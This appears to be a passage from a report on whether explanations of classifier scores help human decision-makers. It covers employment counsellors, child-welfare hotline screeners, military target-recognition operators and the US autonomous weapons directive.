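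Wan and colleagues expected the display to do harm when it listed a factor that contradicted what counsellors already believed. To find such a factor, they analysed data from the centres where counsellors saw no explanations, using LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors. One regression predicted the classifier's rating from the candidate's details, and another predicted whether the counsellor would raise, keep or lower that rating. College education stood out because the classifier tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues therefore inferred the counsellors' belief from their behaviour, and the method assumes that all counsellors shared it.

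The main analysis covers 5,728 high-risk predictions. For the counsellors without explanations, the researchers worked out which factors the display would have listed, so that they could compare similar cases. After allowing for the risk score and the time of year, they estimated that

change in accuracy = −3.5 points − 10.4 points if the list includes college education.

The 95% confidence interval for the additional loss runs from about −16.3 to −4.5 points. A further regression separates the predictions that counsellors kept from those they overrode. Adding up its coefficients gives the last two rows of this table:

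| Change in accuracy with the SHAP factors | College education not listed | College education listed |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk predictions | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Predictions the counsellor kept | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Predictions the counsellor overrode | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

Overriding a high-risk prediction is right only if the prediction was wrong, so the bottom row shows how the explanation changed the share of overrides that corrected an error. When the list included college education, that share was about 19 points lower than with the score alone, so the counsellors became worse at choosing which predictions to override. The last two rows are less reliable than the first because counsellors decided what to override after seeing the display, so the candidates in each row may differ between the two groups.

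The counsellors made worse decisions when they saw a factor that looked wrong to them, although an absurd-looking factor can be a useful warning in other cases. Wan and colleagues suggest that the display drew attention to the disputed factor and away from the rest of the case. A counsellor could also easily misread a SHAP bar for college education as meaning that a degree causes unemployment, and dismiss the prediction.

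The counsellors' belief may have contained some truth. Among counsellors who saw only the score, overrides were 43 points less accurate than kept predictions for most candidates, but only 16 points less accurate where college education would have been on the list. Wan and colleagues accept that in another setting a visible disagreement could improve decisions, if people had information the classifier lacked. They think an organisation can't tell in advance whether it will help or harm.

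Counsellors' confidence did not match their accuracy. When the list included college education, they were about 0.17 points more confident than the comparison group when they kept a prediction and about 0.06 points less confident when they overrode it. They were less accurate than the comparison group in both cases.

### How much six job centres can show

Counsellors at the same centre share a local job market, and probably habits and managers too, so 5,728 cases provide less evidence than 5,728 independent ones would. Wan and colleagues do not report correcting for this, so the confidence interval above is probably too narrow. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three. If explanations had no effect and the comparison used one figure per centre, all three centres with explanations would still do worse than all three without, or all three better, in 2 of the 20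 divisions, or 10% of the time.

The result for college education is somewhat more reliable than this suggests. It compares cases with and without the disputed factor at the same centres, so generally weaker counsellors at one centre could not explain it, though unusual luck among that centre's graduates in finding work could. The trial also continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected some local job markets more than others. The researchers adjusted for the quarter of the year but not for these local differences.

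The published accuracy results cover only high-risk predictions, so they don't show whether explanations helped counsellors notice people the classifier had wrongly rated as safe. The experiment is good evidence that a factor display can make real decisions worse, but weaker evidence of how much worse.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how child welfare hotline workers responded to faulty scores. The workers decide whether to send a report of possible child abuse or neglect for investigation. Since August 2016, a classifier has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from home and the risk that someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels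 the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

Some time after launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the classifier's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or very close, but some differed enough to change whether a case carried the mandatory label.

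| Cases | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

The workers dealt best with scores that were too low. They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations later gave their judgement some support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency provided services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made less difference to what workers did, except in the highest range.

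The workers saw no factor display or written reason, but they had the call and the county's records. The faulty queries had corrupted the classifier's inputs but not those records, so a worker could look up a family's history and find earlier reports that were counted as zero in the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the classifier was introduced, so they knew how to read the raw data. Workers who started later might do worse.

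The study doesn't show that workers recognised the errors. A worker who judged every case from the call and the records, and paid little attention to the score, would have produced much the same pattern. The score did have some influence, because among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the model should have given, and it may still have been right about the child. A few of the recalculated scores also drew on facts that had changed since the call, such as which adult the agency suspected.

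De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what an explanation might have done. If the screen had listed the input values, workers might have seen "no earlier reports" beside a family they knew well and discovered the fault. They might equally have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The employment experiment makes the second possibility more worrying, but nobody has tested either possibility with these workers. Displaying the inputs would help only with errors in the data. If the inputs are correct but the classifier weighs them badly, the display will match the records, and workers who compare the two won't find the problem.

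### Five displays for child-welfare screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 child-welfare social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar score, and asked which explanations they would want. Teams there spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly reading the details, and decide after one or two minutes of discussion.

The researchers first watched three teams judge past cases with only the score. The teams tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their own view, although one team took another look at a family's history because the score was so high. They said they would like to know how the model had reached it. The researchers then designed five displays:

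- the SHAP contribution of each factor to this score
- a "sandbox" where the user changes up to four factors and sees the new score
- the histories of similar children
- the overall importance of each factor to the model
- the range of factor values among past cases with the same score, with the share of those children whom the authorities removed from home.

The screeners rejected the similar-cases display before the formal test. Their training discourages them from deciding one family's case by its resemblance to another, because doing so can create bias or a self-fulfilling prophecy. The fraud analysts had asked for past outcomes, so a display that suits one profession can break another's rules. The screeners also worried that colleagues would read the sandbox as advice on what a family should change.

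In the test, 13 screeners completed 73 case analyses with the other four displays, and 12 data and social scientists completed 75.

| Display | Screeners found it helpful | Scientists found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past cases with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Overall factor importance | 0% | 0% |

The factor display received the most approval by a wide margin, but these figures don't measure decision quality. The case descriptions were real but the factor values were invented, so there were no true outcomes to compare the decisions with. The fraud analysts' approval of a display did not mean that they made better decisions with it.

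The screeners' most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their own judgement. If they thought a score was wrong, they tended to ignore it completely, and Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that they used explanations to correct the model's reasoning. The scientists reported relying heavily on the model in 46.4% of their analyses and the screeners in only 15.6%, which suggests that experiments with lay people may overstate how readily professionals defer to a model.

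The project also showed that people can follow a readable model's arithmetic and still not understand why a factor is there. The model was a regression that adds up weighted factors, so SHAP could report each factor's contribution far more faithfully than it can for a complex classifier, but the display still confused people. One screener objected that missing birth dates for two parents appeared as a strong protective factor. A child's age could also appear twice, once as a number and once as an age group, with very different weights. The researchers merged such factors and reduced the default list from more than 400 factors to ten.

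### Explanations for military target recognition

There is much less public evidence on systems that recognise military targets. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) presents a mock-up for the Future Combat Air System, a European project meant to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to find enemy air defences, in an area where military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. A classifier marks suspected targets in the video, and the operator confirms each one, rejects it or flags it for further investigation.

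A LIME heatmap beside the video shows the parts of the image that supposedly led to the detection. The developers chose LIME because the target classifier, an Airbus product, came to them as a black box. They consider explanations essential for the operator to understand and assess the classifier's output, and they describe the display as a way to keep her in meaningful control.

The mock-up doesn't test that claim. It is meant to prompt discussion of ethics, and although it collects users' reactions, the paper reports no results on their decisions. It also plays a prepared video and loads the heatmaps from a server, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would be ready in time during a flight. It would still make a good basis for an experiment, because the developers scripted the scene on the ground and know what every vehicle is. They could include some false detections, show the heatmap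 to half the operators, and count how many false targets each group confirms.

*AI explainibility and acceptance; a case study for underwater mine hunting*, by Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, describes a test of roughly this kind. Operators looked for mines in images from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines many sonar pulses into one detailed picture of the seabed. The study compared operators working alone, with a classifier, and with a classifier and heatmaps. An earlier paper on the work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures as the probability of classifying an object correctly, the probability of a false alarm, and the time taken.

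The heatmaps slowed the operators down, much as SHAP factors had slowed the fraud analysts, and did not improve their classifications. Half of the operators still saw some use in the heatmaps. The test used images rather than a live search, and looking for an object on the seabed differs from deciding whether to attack a vehicle near people's homes.

No public test has examined whether explanations help operators reject wrong targets, though armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

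### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association noted when it was released that, like the 2012 version, it doesn't define "appropriate levels".

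The directive requires the technology and its data to be open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel", a requirement that Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) identified as new in this version. It also restates the department's ethical principles for AI, under which relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. In both cases these people could be engineers or auditors, so a weapon might comply even if its operator saw no explanation. A separate provision requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable to someone with training, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without indicating why the system classified a particular vehicle as a target.

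The directive also requires realistic testing, to provide confidence that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. Its general requirements do not set a rate at which operators should catch wrong targets. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets to a human planner, although an operator could depend on that software just as heavily.

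The directive's text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions need updating but not rewriting. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or weakened operators' ability to use their judgement.

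### Testimony about time and information

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports what three of them told the commission.

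Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several systems at once could spot a wrong recommendation before it caused harm. She also said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster process makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

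Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to consider how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said that a small change in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. He recommended more education about AI across the armed forces, with specialised training for people who work on targeting.

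These are informed opinions, and none of the seven documents the commission accepted for the record is an experiment with operators. The Pentagon's desire to move faster, however, is documented. Oliverio notes that its 2023 AI adoption strategy names "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around current AI. Operators can meet both the directive's requirement for appropriate judgement and the strategies' requirement for speed only if they can still judge well at the new pace, and no public measurement shows whether they can.

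### What changes outside the laboratory

An operator's available time limits what she can check, and reading an explanation uses some of that time. A child-welfare team with five to ten minutes can read a factor list and still discuss the case, but the same list could take all of a drone operator's time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance. A heatmap that slows an operator down could therefore do harm even if it is faithful, unless it saves her some other work. The NATO paper advises concentrating on the display at high speed, but it doesn't account for the time an explanation takes to read.

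Unlike most laboratory participants, the Allegheny workers also had evidence that the classifier had not processed or had processed wrongly. Employment counsellors similarly meet most candidates in person. In the FCAS mock-up, by contrast, the detections and heatmaps come from the same video the operator is watching. A lorry that looks like a missile launcher from the air may fool both the classifier and the operator. A heatmap over the lorry adds no independent evidence, but a second sensor or a report from the ground would.

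Such evidence helps only people who know how to interpret it. They may lose that skill once a classifier does most of the analysis, or new staff may never learn it. A draft US defence bill would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though in July 2026 it was uncertain whether the bill would pass.

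Responsibility for a decision can make people rely on a system less or more. Some research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that people rely less blindly on a system when they must answer for the result. But an organisation can also make agreement the easier choice. Allegheny workers needed permission to close a case with the mandatory label, but not to investigate it. They still closed about a third of those cases, which suggests that staff will override a system despite some inconvenience if they have good grounds and the authority to act on them.

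Feedback is slow in all these settings and often one-sided. The employment counsellors never learned whether their ratings had been right, and the outcome took at least a year to appear. At a child-abuse hotline, an investigation shows whether a family needed help, but a worker may hear nothing more about a case she closed unless someone reports the child again. Wood proposes that handlers learn through long practice how a system behaves, but to do that they need to find out when it was wrong. Otherwise, an operator could work with a classifier for years and learn only how often she agrees with it.

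The kind of task may also determine which mistake people make. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish forecasts, such as whether someone will find work, from diagnoses, where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Researchers have mostly studied distrust of a system in forecasting, and overreliance in diagnosis and in settings such as aircraft cockpits. The employment counsellors fit this pattern, because they usually did worse when they overrode a high-risk prediction than when they kept it. Recognising a vehicle is a diagnosis, so a targeting operator may be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one. A display that drew attention to a doubtful factor might help the operator even though it harmed the counsellors' decisions, but only an experiment with targeting operators could show this.
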